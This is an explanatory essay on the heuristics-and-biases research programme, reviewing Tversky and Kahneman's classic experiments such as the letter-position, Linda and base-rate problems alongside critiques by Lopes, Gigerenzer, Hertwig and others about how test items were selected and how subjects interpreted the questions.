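# The rhetoric of irrationality: do heuristics-and-biases studies rest on misleading assumptions?

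## How an experiment comes to show that people are irrational

The heuristics-and-biases programme is psychological research on how people judge probabilities and frequencies. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started it in 1969. They explained many everyday judgements by mental shortcuts, which they studied mainly through the errors the shortcuts produce. Many readers, including many outside psychology, took the results as proof that people reason badly. Others dispute that reading. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer attacked the standards the researchers used to mark answers wrong, and the decision researcher Lola Lopes argued in *The Rhetoric of Irrationality* (1991) that published accounts misrepresent what the experiments imply.

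In an early experiment reported in *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether R occurs more often as the first or the third letter of words in ordinary English text, leaving aside words of one or two letters. They asked the same question about K, L, N and V. For most of the letters, 105 people favoured the first position. The median estimate for each letter was that words with it in first place outnumber words with it in third place by two to one. In fact all five letters occur more often in third place, and for K the true ratio is about two to one in favour of third place. Paying people for accuracy in another version of the experiment had no effect.

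Their explanation was that people answer by trying to think of examples. Words that start with R (road) come to mind more easily than words with R in third place (car). People treat this ease as a measure of how many such words there are, and most of them get the answer wrong in the same direction. A reader who has just made the same mistake may go further and conclude that people cannot be trusted to judge how common things are, but data on five letters are far from enough to support that.

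### Heuristics, biases and norms

A heuristic is a simple mental procedure that replaces a harder calculation. People can't count the words of English in their heads, so they judge by how easily examples come to mind. A norm is the rule or standard by which an answer is right or wrong. In the letter experiment, the norm was a published word count. A bias is a systematic departure of judgements from the chosen norm. The errors in the experiment were systematic because they leaned towards the first position, whereas scattered errors would tend to cancel out. This definition leaves open the disputed question of whether a bias is also a fault in the person who shows it.

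Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, compared heuristics to the way people judge distance. The more sharply an object appears, the closer it looks. This is a decent rule, because in any given scene the farther objects do look more blurred. But people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. The same rule therefore produces both good and bad judgements. The comparison with vision also gave the programme the term "cognitive illusion" for a judgement error as systematic as a visual illusion.

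Availability is the heuristic at work in the letter question: judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman thought it generally a valid clue, because frequent things are easier to recall than rare ones. They also checked that people can gauge the ease in question. Subjects had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could build in two minutes from a grid of nine letters. Across sixteen such grids, the average estimates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of words people actually built. (This establishes that people know what will come easily to them. It does not establish how well ease tracks frequency in the world.)

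Representativeness means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. The standard example is Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as shy, tidy, helpful and fond of detail. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people rank Steve's possible occupations by how well he fits the stereotype of each, so they think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer. But there are many more farmers than librarians, and the judgement should take that into account. How common a feature is in the relevant population, before any evidence about the individual case, is called its base rate. Steve would resemble a librarian just as much if there were only ten librarians in the country, so a person who judges by resemblance alone will ignore the base rate.

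### Two rules of probability

The researchers could check answers about the letter R against a fact. Many of the other experiments have no such fact, so the researchers compare answers with a rule instead, usually one of two.

The conjunction rule states that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. Suppose that 10 women in a group of 100 are bank tellers, and 3 of those 10 are also active feminists. A woman picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being a bank teller and a 3 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller. If all 10 tellers were feminists, the two probabilities would be equal, but the second can never exceed the first.

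The best-known test of this rule describes an invented woman named Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *The study of statistical intuitions*, reported that 86 per cent of a large sample of undergraduates without statistical training chose the feminist bank teller, as did 50 per cent of psychology graduate students. But when the researchers put the two statements in a list of eight, more than 80 per cent of both groups ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable than the bank teller. The researchers again attributed this to representativeness, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

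Bayes's rule prescribes how evidence should change a probability. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

The base rate enters the calculation as P(H), the probability before the evidence arrives. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also comes out positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one sick person tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 healthy ones. Only one of these roughly 51 people has the disease, so the probability that a person who tests positive has it is just under 2 per cent (0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0196).

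In 1978 Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys gave this problem to faculty, staff and fourth-year students at Harvard Medical School. Samuels and Stich (2015) report in *Irrationality* that 18 per cent gave an answer close to 2 per cent, and 45 per cent said 95 per cent. The answer of 95 per cent comes from subtracting the 5 per cent false-positive rate from 100 per cent, without accounting for how rare the disease is.

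The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Kahneman and Tversky used this form in an experiment with engineers and lawyers. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a pool of 100 professionals, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. One group was told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. Suppose that a sketch is twice as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer. The odds should then be 14 to 3 in the first group (about 82 per cent) and 6 to 7 in the second (about 46 per cent). The likelihood ratio for a given sketch is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one compares them, and the odds should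 differ by a factor of (7/3)², or 5.44. The design is neat because the researchers did not need to know how informative a sketch was.

The two groups gave essentially the same answers. The researchers wrote one sketch, of a man named Dick, to include nothing that bore on his profession, and both groups answered 50 per cent. Yet subjects who received no sketch correctly answered 70 and 30 per cent.

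### How opinion turned

A few years earlier, psychologists had taken a much kinder view of such abilities. Ward Edwards, who founded the experimental study of decision making, and his group at the University of Michigan tested people with bags of poker chips. A subject knew that one bag held mostly red chips and another mostly blue, saw chips drawn from one of them, and estimated the probability that this was the mostly red bag. People moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. Edwards called them conservative, meaning that they followed Bayes's rule but gave the evidence too little weight.

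In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments of this general kind under the title "Man as an intuitive statistician". They concluded, according to Lejarraga and Hertwig's *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (2021), that probability theory and statistics can serve as the basis for psychological models of how people draw inferences. Peterson and Beach wrote that people have to gamble on incomplete information and that "man gambles well".

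The challenge in *Subjective Probability* (Kahneman and Tversky 1972) concerned the kind of error people make more than its size. An urn problem from the 1974 article illustrates this. Two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one third are another, and the question is whether red or white is the majority. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that red is the majority, and each white ball halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. A draw of 4 red and 1 white gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, while a draw of 12 red and 8 white gives 2⁴, or 16 to 1. Most people find the smaller sample more convincing, because 80 per cent of it is red, against 60 per cent of the larger one. Someone who followed Bayes's rule too cautiously would give odds that were too low for both samples but would still rank the larger one as stronger evidence, which most subjects did not. Such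 results led to the much-quoted line that in evaluating evidence man "is not Bayesian at all", and to the remark that they are "discouraging" for anyone who sees people as reasonable intuitive statisticians.

The 1974 article in *Science* brought this work together for a general scientific readership and added a third heuristic, anchoring, in which people start from an initial number and adjust it too little. Within seven years the field had gone from one general verdict to nearly the opposite one. Lejarraga and Hertwig trace much of this change to method. After comparing 604 experiments, they concluded that the older research had let people learn from a series of observations, whereas the newer research mostly gave them a written description and asked for one answer. The 1972 paper provides some support for this. In it, Kahneman and Tversky noted that the difference between the counts does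 affect people's estimates when they see the chips drawn one after another. They attributed this to people adjusting by a constant amount at each draw. That may be right, but the pessimistic result still held most clearly for samples shown all at once.

### What the founders claimed

Looking back after a decade in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) wrote that they had compared intuitive judgement with the principles of probability and statistics, looked for heuristics and the biases that go with them, and tried to work out what the gap between intuition and those principles means in theory and practice. Errors were a means to an end, much as students of memory learn from forgetting. In the paper that reported the Linda figures, Kahneman and Tversky gave three reasons for emphasising errors. Errors expose intellectual limits and suggest improvements, they often reveal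 the procedure behind a judgement, and they help to map which statistical principles people find unintuitive.

Tversky and Kahneman's descriptions of how well heuristics work vary. The introduction to their *Science* article calls heuristics "quite useful", though they sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors", and the summary calls them "highly economical and usually effective". Two years earlier, they had written that heuristics "sometimes yield reasonable estimates and quite often do not". It is hard to get one success rate from these phrases, and the experiments could not have supplied one. "Usually effective" was a reasonable supposition about how memory and experience work, but as Lejarraga and Hertwig point out, neither the founders nor their close collaborators investigated the possible advantages of heuristics empirically.

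Kahneman and Tversky were also more careful about the word "error" than their reputation suggests. They wrote that when an answer seems to contradict a fact or a rule, the subject may have misunderstood the question or the investigator may have misread the answer. They warned equally against treating reasonable answers as mistakes and against excusing every answer. In the same paper they conceded that the study of errors, though only a method, had become "a significant part of the message".

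### From "most subjects gave answer B" to "people are irrational"

The full inference runs through seven assumptions, and a reader can easily pass over most of them.

1. The questions are a fair test. Performance on them has to indicate how people do on questions of that kind, including the ones the researchers did not ask.
2. Subjects understand the questions as the experimenter does. If "Linda is a bank teller" means something else to them, they have answered a different question, perhaps correctly.
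3. The chosen rule fits the problem. Bayes's rule gives 2 per cent for the disease test only if 1 in 1,000 is the right starting probability for the person who took it.
4. The researchers have applied the rule correctly. The answer key needs checking too, along with anything it quietly assumes, such as a test that never misses a case.
5. Breaking the rule is a fault. A bias is by definition a departure from a norm, and it takes a further argument to show that the departure is a defect or costs the person anything.
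6. The rule has authority over the subject. Something must make it true that people ought to reason by this rule, including people who have never heard of it or who reject it.
7. The fault lies in the mind and generalises to everyday life. The error has to come from how people think, rather than from an unusual task, and it has to turn up outside the laboratory.

Critics have attacked every one of these steps, but their objections do not all apply to the same experiments. The norm for the letter question is a word count, so the choice of rule and its authority are hard to dispute, and the inference depends almost entirely on whether the letters were a fair test and whether the result generalises. In the Linda problem the arithmetic is beyond dispute, and the argument is mostly about what subjects took the sentences to mean. The disease problem depends heavily on the choice of starting probability.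 A successful objection to one experiment may therefore leave the others unaffected, so defenders of the programme can accept a criticism of Linda and still defend the rest. But even many experiments do not make the inference safe if each of them fails at some step.

How many of the steps an experiment needs depends on whether the conclusion is the modest claim that people use heuristics which sometimes err or the strong claim that people are irrational. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, found both claims in the literature, occasionally a few lines apart. They cite a 1976 paper in which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein first conclude that people lack the correct mental programs for many important judgements, then extend the claim from many judgements to almost all by adding that human beings never had the chance to evolve an intellect able to deal conceptually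 with uncertainty.

The strong claim also goes beyond saying that people make mistakes, which nobody denies. Samuels and Stich explain it using the distinction linguists draw between competence and performance. A tired speaker can garble a sentence and still know the grammar of the language. Similarly, someone might know the right principles of reasoning but slip in applying them. According to the strong claim, ordinary people lack these principles and have only heuristics to use instead.

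That conclusion requires all seven assumptions to hold across a wide range of tasks. The modest claim needs only a handful of unusual questions, as long as they distinguish people who use the shortcut from people who do not. An occasional wrong answer shows that the shortcut can fail, but not how often it does. The modest claim also does not require treating an error as a fault in the person.

Samuels and colleagues regard the idea that people have only defective heuristics as a rhetorical flourish, far stronger than the evidence supports. They add that the founders, Tversky and Kahneman, rejected it in their more careful writing, where they allowed that people also use other procedures and claimed only that intuitive predictions are "highly sensitive to representativeness". The engineers-and-lawyers experiment had already provided some evidence for Samuels and colleagues' view, because subjects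 who were given no personality sketch correctly used the base rate they had been told.

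## Choosing questions on which the heuristic fails

Wrong answers count against people's reasoning only if the questions test it fairly, and Lopes's central argument is that the logic of the early experiments made a fair test impossible. Lopes examined six experiments from the papers Tversky and Kahneman published between 1971 and 1973, along with the *Science* article that summarised them. In each experiment, people who follow probability theory (or know the relevant facts) give one answer and people who use the heuristic give the other. In this method, known as strong inference, the researcher finds a case where two hypotheses predict different results, so that the result eliminates one of them.

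A problem from the 1973 paper on availability shows how carefully a question must be designed for the heuristic to fail. Tversky and Kahneman showed people two grids of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two. A path runs from top to bottom through one cross in each row, so the first grid has 8³ paths and the second has 2⁹, both 512. Paths in the first grid are shorter and easier to tell apart, so someone who judges by availability should think there are more of them. Of 54 people, 46 did, and the median estimates were 40 paths for the first grid and 18 for the second. If the second grid had had only eight rows, it would have contained 256 paths, and the same answer would have been correct. Nobody could then have told whether people had reached it by calculation or by availability.

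Lopes accepted this as a way to find out how people think. She found the result unsurprising, since few would have expected untrained people to know much about combinations or the third letters of words. She thought the problems were valuable as thought experiments, because they draw attention to psychological variables that the mathematics leaves out. But she objected to treating the answers as a measure of ability. The researchers need questions on which the heuristic fails, so it gives a wrong answer to every question in such a test. A long run of wrong answers then tempts readers to conclude that people judge badly because they use heuristics.

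A high error rate in these experiments doesn't imply a high error rate in everyday life. Suppose 70 per cent of people use a heuristic and the rest know the right answer. An experiment that asks only questions on which the heuristic fails will find that 70 per cent of answers are wrong. If the heuristic works for 95 per cent of the questions people meet in ordinary life, their everyday error rate is 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5 per cent. If it works for only 40 per cent of them, the rate is 0.70 × 0.60, or 42 per cent. The experiment gives the same result in both cases because it estimates how many people use the heuristic. Finding out how often the heuristic fails in ordinary life would take a different study.

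### Twelve consonants against eight

Lopes's main example is the letter question. The 1973 paper explains how the researchers chose R and the other four consonants. They started from a published word count in which eight consonants appear more often in third place than in first. They dropped X and Z because they are rare, and D because it is more common in third place only in three-letter words. That left K, L, N, R and V.

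The other 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in first place. Someone who answers "first" for every consonant therefore scores 12 out of 20 on the whole set and 0 out of 5 on the letters in the experiment. Lopes says the researchers chose R rather than, say, B because B would have been useless to them. A person who says that B is more common in first place is right, and may either know this or be judging by how easily the words come to mind. She calls the selection "not malicious", since only the third-place letters could separate the two explanations. In her account, we can conclude that people use heuristics but not that their judgements are generally poor.

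A score of 12 out of 20 is still weak support for the heuristic. It is only slightly better than tossing a coin, and it gives a rare letter like J as much weight as R. Vowels also tend to be more common in the third position than the first, so someone who answered "first" for the whole alphabet would probably do worse. Lopes's argument depends on the fact that a score of zero on selected letters is compatible with many different scores on the full set, not on the heuristic being good.

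Some other results in the same paper are less exposed to this objection. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of a given size can be formed from ten people, for every size from two to eight. The true number rises to 252 for committees of five and then falls, because choosing eight members is the same as choosing the two to leave out. People's estimates mostly fell as the committees grew, and they were far too low for nearly every size. The researchers hadn't picked out the sizes at which people fail. One can still object to their choice of subject, since few people ever need to count committees.

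They also cite a 1966 study by Phillips in which six editors of a student publication judged whether pairs of letters came from the beginnings or the ends of words. All six leaned towards the beginnings. The finding is small and incidental, but the pairs were sampled from the editors' own writing.

### A wider set of letters

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested 13 letters, including vowels, a wider range than in the original 1973 experiment. Almost every textbook of cognitive psychology cited the 1973 finding by then, but Sedlmeier and his colleagues could find only one published attempt to repeat it, a one-page article by Peter White. Their own three studies were in German and compared first place with second, so they aren't exact repeats either. The letters ranged from C, with about 10 per cent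 of its first- and second-place occurrences in first place, to G, with nearly 99 per cent.

They began by measuring availability directly, which the original letter study had not done. They gave 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a given letter in first or second place, and asked another 20 students to name one such word as fast as possible. On both measures, students recalled first-place words at least as easily as second-place words for every letter. People who judge frequency by ease of recall should therefore have favoured first place for nearly every letter.

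But in the second study, 390 Munich students each judged a single letter, and their estimates largely followed the true order of the letters. For C, R, N and L, which are more common in second place in German, the median estimate for first place never exceeded 50 per cent. A prediction based on the true frequencies correlated with the estimates at 0.65, compared with 0.35 and 0.45 for the two based on availability. In the third study, students produced words for 90 seconds at a time before making any estimates, which should have encouraged them to rely on recall. Their estimates for first place rose slightly, but the order of the letters stayed the same.

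People's one consistent error was to pull their estimates towards the middle (regression to the mean). Sedlmeier and colleagues had predicted this from older data, and assumed that the distance between the true share and 50 per cent would shrink by 70 per cent. German R occurs in first place about 20 per cent of the time, so the predicted estimate is 20 + 0.7 × 30, or 41 per cent. For G, whose true share is 99 per cent, the predicted estimate is about 65 per cent.

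Testing only one kind of letter can therefore create an apparent bias towards first place. Sedlmeier and colleagues point out that if they had used only C, R, N and L, they would have found that people overestimate how often letters come first, as the 1973 paper reported. With all eight of their consonants included, they found that people underestimate how often letters come first when those letters are more common there.

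White's study is closer to the original because it was in English. It used the same five consonants and added F, G, J, M and Q, which are more common in first place than in third. Most people were right about each of the added letters and about N, R and V, but wrong about K and L. The majority was therefore right about eight of the ten letters, compared with none of the five in 1973.

It is still unclear why the results differ. The selection of letters explains why researchers would draw different conclusions from the same pattern of answers, but not why most people got R wrong in 1973 and right in White's study. Whether people judged a letter alone or among others is an unlikely cause, since Sedlmeier and colleagues found that it made no difference. They also suggest that the original subjects may have failed to follow the instruction to leave out one- and two-letter words. That explanation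 seems weak too, because few such words contain any of the five letters. The letter bias therefore looks uncertain, and it is a shaky basis for general claims about how people judge frequency.

The later work also casts doubt on something Lopes was willing to grant. She accepted that a person who puts R in first place must be relying on availability. But in another article from 1991, she and Gregg Oden suggested that people may know that most consonants are more common in first place without knowing which ones are the exceptions. It would be sensible for such a person to answer "first" for R. The share of consonants that favour first place is 60 per cent, and the median estimate in the original study works out at 67 per cent. Strong inference can only choose between the hypotheses the researcher has thought of, and here a third one predicts much the same answers. (In the German studies this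 third hypothesis did worse than the assumption that people keep track of individual letters.)

### Is the study of errors a defence?

Kahneman and Tversky defended the study of errors by comparing it with the study of forgetting. This is a convincing reply to someone who thinks it unfair to look for errors at all. If a shortcut and a calculation lead to the same answer, researchers can't tell from the answer which one a person used.

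Lopes agrees with all of this, so it doesn't answer her. The defence justifies choosing questions on which the heuristic fails, but she is asking what one may conclude about people's judgement from questions chosen that way. The comparison with memory helps her case. Psychologists who study forgetting also measure how much people remember, using lists of words that they haven't selected for being easy to forget, so they can say both how memory fails and how often. The early work on heuristics showed how judgement fails but not how often.

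A defender could reply that what matters is how people reach their answers, not how often they are right. Someone who says that B is more common as a first letter because words starting with B come to mind easily gets the right answer without knowing anything about B. If people ignore a principle on questions where this leads them to a wrong answer, they probably also ignore it on questions they happen to get right. I think this is the better reply. It protects the claim that people lack a certain kind of knowledge, but it gives up the claim that their judgements are usually wrong. Many readers took away that second claim, and it would matter most to anybody deciding whether to rely on people's judgement.

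### Questions drawn at random

Lopes's objection goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who argued from the 1940s onwards that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people. He proposed representative design, which means drawing test items from the environment in which people normally make judgements instead of choosing them for their effect. Lejarraga and Hertwig recount his complaint that psychologists apply a double standard, worrying about whether their subjects represent the population but generalising freely from whatever tasks they happened to set. In 1983 Ward Edwards made the same complaint about research on biases, and added that he was ashamed of his own part in starting that research.

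Research on overconfidence provides the clearest test of Brunswik's idea. In the standard experiment, people answer questions with two options and state how sure they are of each answer, from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent. They are overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the percentage of questions they get right. By the early 1980s, overconfidence was among the most robust findings in the field, and warnings and rewards did little to reduce it.

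Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that the questions were responsible. Suppose a German has to say which of two cities is larger and doesn't know their populations. One useful cue is whether a city has a football team in the top national league. Gigerenzer and his colleagues checked all the pairs of large West German cities in which only one had such a team, and that city was the larger in 91 per cent of them. Someone who has learned this pattern should choose the city with the team and be about 91 per cent confident.

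Now suppose a quiz-setter takes nine pairs for which the cue fails and nine for which it works. The same person gets half right and is still 91 per cent confident, so the quiz shows 41 points of overconfidence. Real quizzes contain questions on which the cue fails. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets it wrong (the answer is Rome), and a quiz is much more likely to include it than a comparison between Rome and Berlin.

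To test the theory, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used all 300 possible pairs. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered a question about each pair and 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They got 52.9 per cent of the general-knowledge questions right with an average confidence of 66.7 per cent, which is the usual overconfidence. This overconfidence disappeared on the city pairs, as the theory predicted. When students said they were completely certain, they were right 72.4 per cent of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 90.8 per cent on the city pairs.

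In a similar comparison in 1994, Peter Juslin found clear overconfidence on questions that people had picked as good tests of knowledge, and very little on questions drawn at random from the same subject matter. A later analysis of many studies, which Sedlmeier and colleagues cite, also found less overconfidence with representative questions.

The Konstanz students also estimated how many of every 50 questions they had answered correctly. Their confidence in their general-knowledge answers implied about 33 correct out of 50, but they estimated about 25 and actually got about 26. On the city pairs, they underestimated their score by around nine in every 50. Similarly, people in a study by May got 72 per cent of the answers right. Their mean confidence was 81 per cent, nine points too high, but they estimated that they had got only 63 per cent right, nine points too low.

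Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by saying that people think about cities when asked about one pair of cities, but think about earlier quizzes, which they remember as tricky, when asked about their total score. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, went further and denied that overconfidence in single answers breaks any rule of probability, because on one view probability applies only to long runs of events. Even if that is right, anyone who relies on a colleague's "90 per cent sure" will want to know how often such statements turn out to be true.

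A stronger reply from defenders of the older finding was that random sampling doesn't always eliminate overconfidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, drew pairs of American states at random and asked people which state had the larger population, the higher voter turnout or the higher rate of high-school graduation. On turnout and graduation, people did about as well as they would have by guessing, but their confidence was noticeably higher than their accuracy. These questions were hard, but nobody had chosen the pairs to mislead.

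This counts against the prediction that difficulty should make no difference once the questions are representative. Gigerenzer and colleagues could reply that their theory assumes people know the environment well enough to have learned which cues work, and that few people have much experience of comparing graduation rates. But the theory then predicts well-judged confidence only in familiar environments, and people also have to make decisions in unfamiliar ones.

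Forecasts of real events are another test, because the forecaster's errors can't be blamed on someone's choice of quiz questions. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, 2013) studied a decade of stock-market forecasts by financial executives at American companies. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the coming year's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36 per cent of the time. Forecasts made in the same year concern the same market, so thousands of them amount to far fewer independent tests, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

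Part of the confusion comes from using "overconfidence" for several things. Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. On hard tasks, people often overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they often underestimate their scores but think they did better. The executives' narrow ranges belong to the third kind. So the choice of questions explains much, but not all, of the overconfidence in quizzes, and evidence about one kind can't settle the matter for the others.

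### Learning the odds and reading them

An experiment can also depart from ordinary life by giving people written figures for things they would normally learn from experience. Lejarraga and Hertwig trace much of the fall in psychologists' opinion of human judgement to this practice. They coded 163 experiments from Peterson and Beach's favourable review and the 30 experiments in Tversky and Kahneman's four founding papers.

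| Feature of the experiments | Peterson and Beach's review | Tversky and Kahneman's papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical materials, such as chips or dice | 66% | 3% |
| Asked for more than one response | 99% | 70% |
| Concerned people rather than objects | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of responses per person | 77.5 | 3 |

The rest of the 604 experiments came from later research on Bayesian reasoning, the conjunction rule, anchoring and framing (the effect of describing the same choice in different words), and mostly used the newer method. Lejarraga and Hertwig also looked for other differences between the two groups of experiments that might explain the change of opinion. The groups offered incentives about equally often (in 37 and 33 per cent of experiments) and covered broadly the same kinds of statistical judgement. Any differences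 in the type of participant or their expertise seemed unlikely to matter.

The original studies can't show whether the difference in method caused the difference in results, because they measured different things. Edwards's group plotted hundreds of estimates from each of a few people, while Kahneman and Tversky reported one median estimate from a group of about 56. More recent experiments have compared the two methods directly. In one, Armstrong and Spaniol gave 160 adults information about medical screening tests, either as a written passage with statistics or as a series of slides showing individual patients. Errors were about five times as large with the written version. In another comparison that Lejarraga and Hertwig report, adults gave the correct probability in 18 per cent of responses after reading a description and in 79 per cent after learning from experience.

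Research on infants suggests the same thing. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, review experiments in which a researcher draws balls from a closed box and then reveals the contents. Babies as young as eight months look longer when the sample doesn't match the box, for instance when mostly red balls have come out of a mostly white box. Psychologists interpret longer looks as a sign of surprise. Apes and some parrots also seem able to tell likely samples from unlikely ones. Schulze and Hertwig suggest that adults look worse by comparison partly because researchers give them text to read, which they can't do with babies.

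These comparisons involve tasks of unequal difficulty. A baby who stares at an unlikely sample hasn't had to work out a probability, and an adult who answers "95 per cent" to the disease problem has attempted something much harder. The tasks in the experiments with adults also differ. Someone who sees patients one by one can get the answer by remembering how many of those with a positive test were ill. The written version gives the base rate and the accuracy of the test separately, so the reader has to combine them. The jump from 18 to 79 per cent shows that people can reach the right answer when the information comes in a convenient form, but not that they could apply Bayes's rule all along.

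The older experiments didn't resemble everyday life either. As Lejarraga and Hertwig acknowledge, bags of poker chips are hardly a natural environment, and neither research tradition paid much attention to representative design. The two verdicts also differed less than it sounds, since Edwards's group had already found that people give new evidence too little weight. Lopes (1992), in *Three Misleading Assumptions in the Customary Rhetoric of the Bias Literature*, rejected the idea that psychologists before the 1970s had generally presumed people to be rational.

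Experience can also mislead. People who learn about gambles by sampling the outcomes tend to choose as if rare events mattered less than they should, while people who read the probabilities choose as if rare events mattered more. Small samples are part of the reason, since someone who draws only a few times may never see the rare outcome. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it, also persists with experience.

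Morais and Hertwig, in *Experimental Methods Are Not Neutral Tools*, call the change of method a "key factor" in the change of opinion, and the direct comparisons make that plausible. It is harder to tell how large a factor it was, because Tversky and Kahneman removed practice and feedback at the same time as they began choosing problems that would set heuristics against the rules of probability. A comparison of the two periods can't separate these effects. Written problems still matter, because patients read about test results and voters read about risks, usually without practice or feedback. The poor results with written statistics apply to them, provided that the researchers' problems resemble what they have to read.

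## Whether subjects answer the question the experimenter meant

Critics of the Linda problem argue that many readers sensibly interpret it differently than the researchers intended, and give a good answer to the question as they understood it.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) wrote Linda's character sketch to fit an active feminist but not a bank teller. They asked 88 students how closely she resembles a typical member of each group, and 85 per cent put feminist first, feminist bank teller second and bank teller last. That order is reasonable, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller. But people gave much the same order when asked how probable each statement was. In the simplest version, 142 students at the University of British Columbia chose between a statement that Linda is a bank teller and a statement that she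 is a bank teller and an active feminist, and 85 per cent thought the second more probable.

Judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller breaks the conjunction rule, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Applying the rule requires no information about Linda or about how many women work in banks. When the researchers left out the sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

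Once subjects had read the sketch of Linda, the error was hard to remove. The researchers showed 58 students two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and one that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second convinced 65 per cent of them. Statistical training did reduce the error. On a nine-point scale, 82 per cent of undergraduates rated the longer statement as more likely, compared with 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

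Tversky and Kahneman reserved the word "fallacy" for mistakes that most people would admit to after an explanation, and that weren't merely about words. They thought one of their own earlier results might fail this test. Most people had judged a description more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher, but in ordinary speech "teacher" may leave out those who teach sport. In the Linda problem, most students did not defend their answers. After accepting the rule, one said "I thought you only asked for my opinion", which sounds at least partly like a misunderstanding.

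### What the words could mean

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful, and so will say relevant things and give as much information as the listener needs. The Linda problem violates this expectation because most of its text describes Linda's character, which is irrelevant under the conjunction rule. A reader who assumes that the description is there for a reason will look for an interpretation of the question that makes it relevant.

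Subjects may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. The students then had to explain the task to an imaginary participant who didn't know the German word for probability. The researchers classed only 7 of their 39 paraphrases (18 per cent) as mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. When the students chose meanings from a list, 56 of their 64 choices (88 per cent) were non-mathematical.

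It doesn't follow that most of these students had correctly answered a different question. Their most common paraphrase was "possibility", and the rule holds for possibility too: if Linda could be a feminist bank teller, she could be a bank teller. "Plausibility" would better explain their answers, since a detailed story can be more coherent than a bare statement, but it made up only 8 of the 64 choices. The students also gave their paraphrases after answering, so some may have described how they reached their answer rather than what they thought the question meant.

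Hertwig and Gigerenzer therefore had people first say how typical Linda is of each group. That question gives the description of her a purpose, so a further question about probability presumably asks for something new. With the extra question, errors fell from 88 to 59 per cent. Among students who thought aloud, errors fell from 82 to 27 per cent, and the researchers could not explain why thinking aloud made such a difference. Of the 16 students in this group who followed the rule, only five mentioned that one category includes the other. Seven thought that nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller, so their answers fit the rule even though they had not applied it.

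Readers may also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, because the other option mentions feminism. The sketch then helps them choose between the options. Hertwig and Gigerenzer put the share of people who read it this way at 20 to 50 per cent across studies, and in their own it was 6 out of 17. Several researchers have tried to block this reading by rewording the problem:

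| Change to the Linda problem | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 82% | 57% |
| "Bank teller, regardless of whether or not she is also active" | 77% | 56% |
| Extra option: a bank teller who is not a feminist | 80% | 77% |
| "May or may not be active", with a question about Linda in ten years | 75% | 21% |

These results vary too much to give a single figure. The extra option made almost no difference, although it should have worked well, since a helpful speaker wouldn't list the same possibility twice. The biggest fall came in a study that also moved the question ten years into the future. Dulany and Hilton tested this more directly in 1991 by asking people what they had understood. Of 61 people, 32 appeared to break the rule, but only 16 of those had taken "bank teller" to include feminists. On that count,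 26 per cent of the 61 made a real error.

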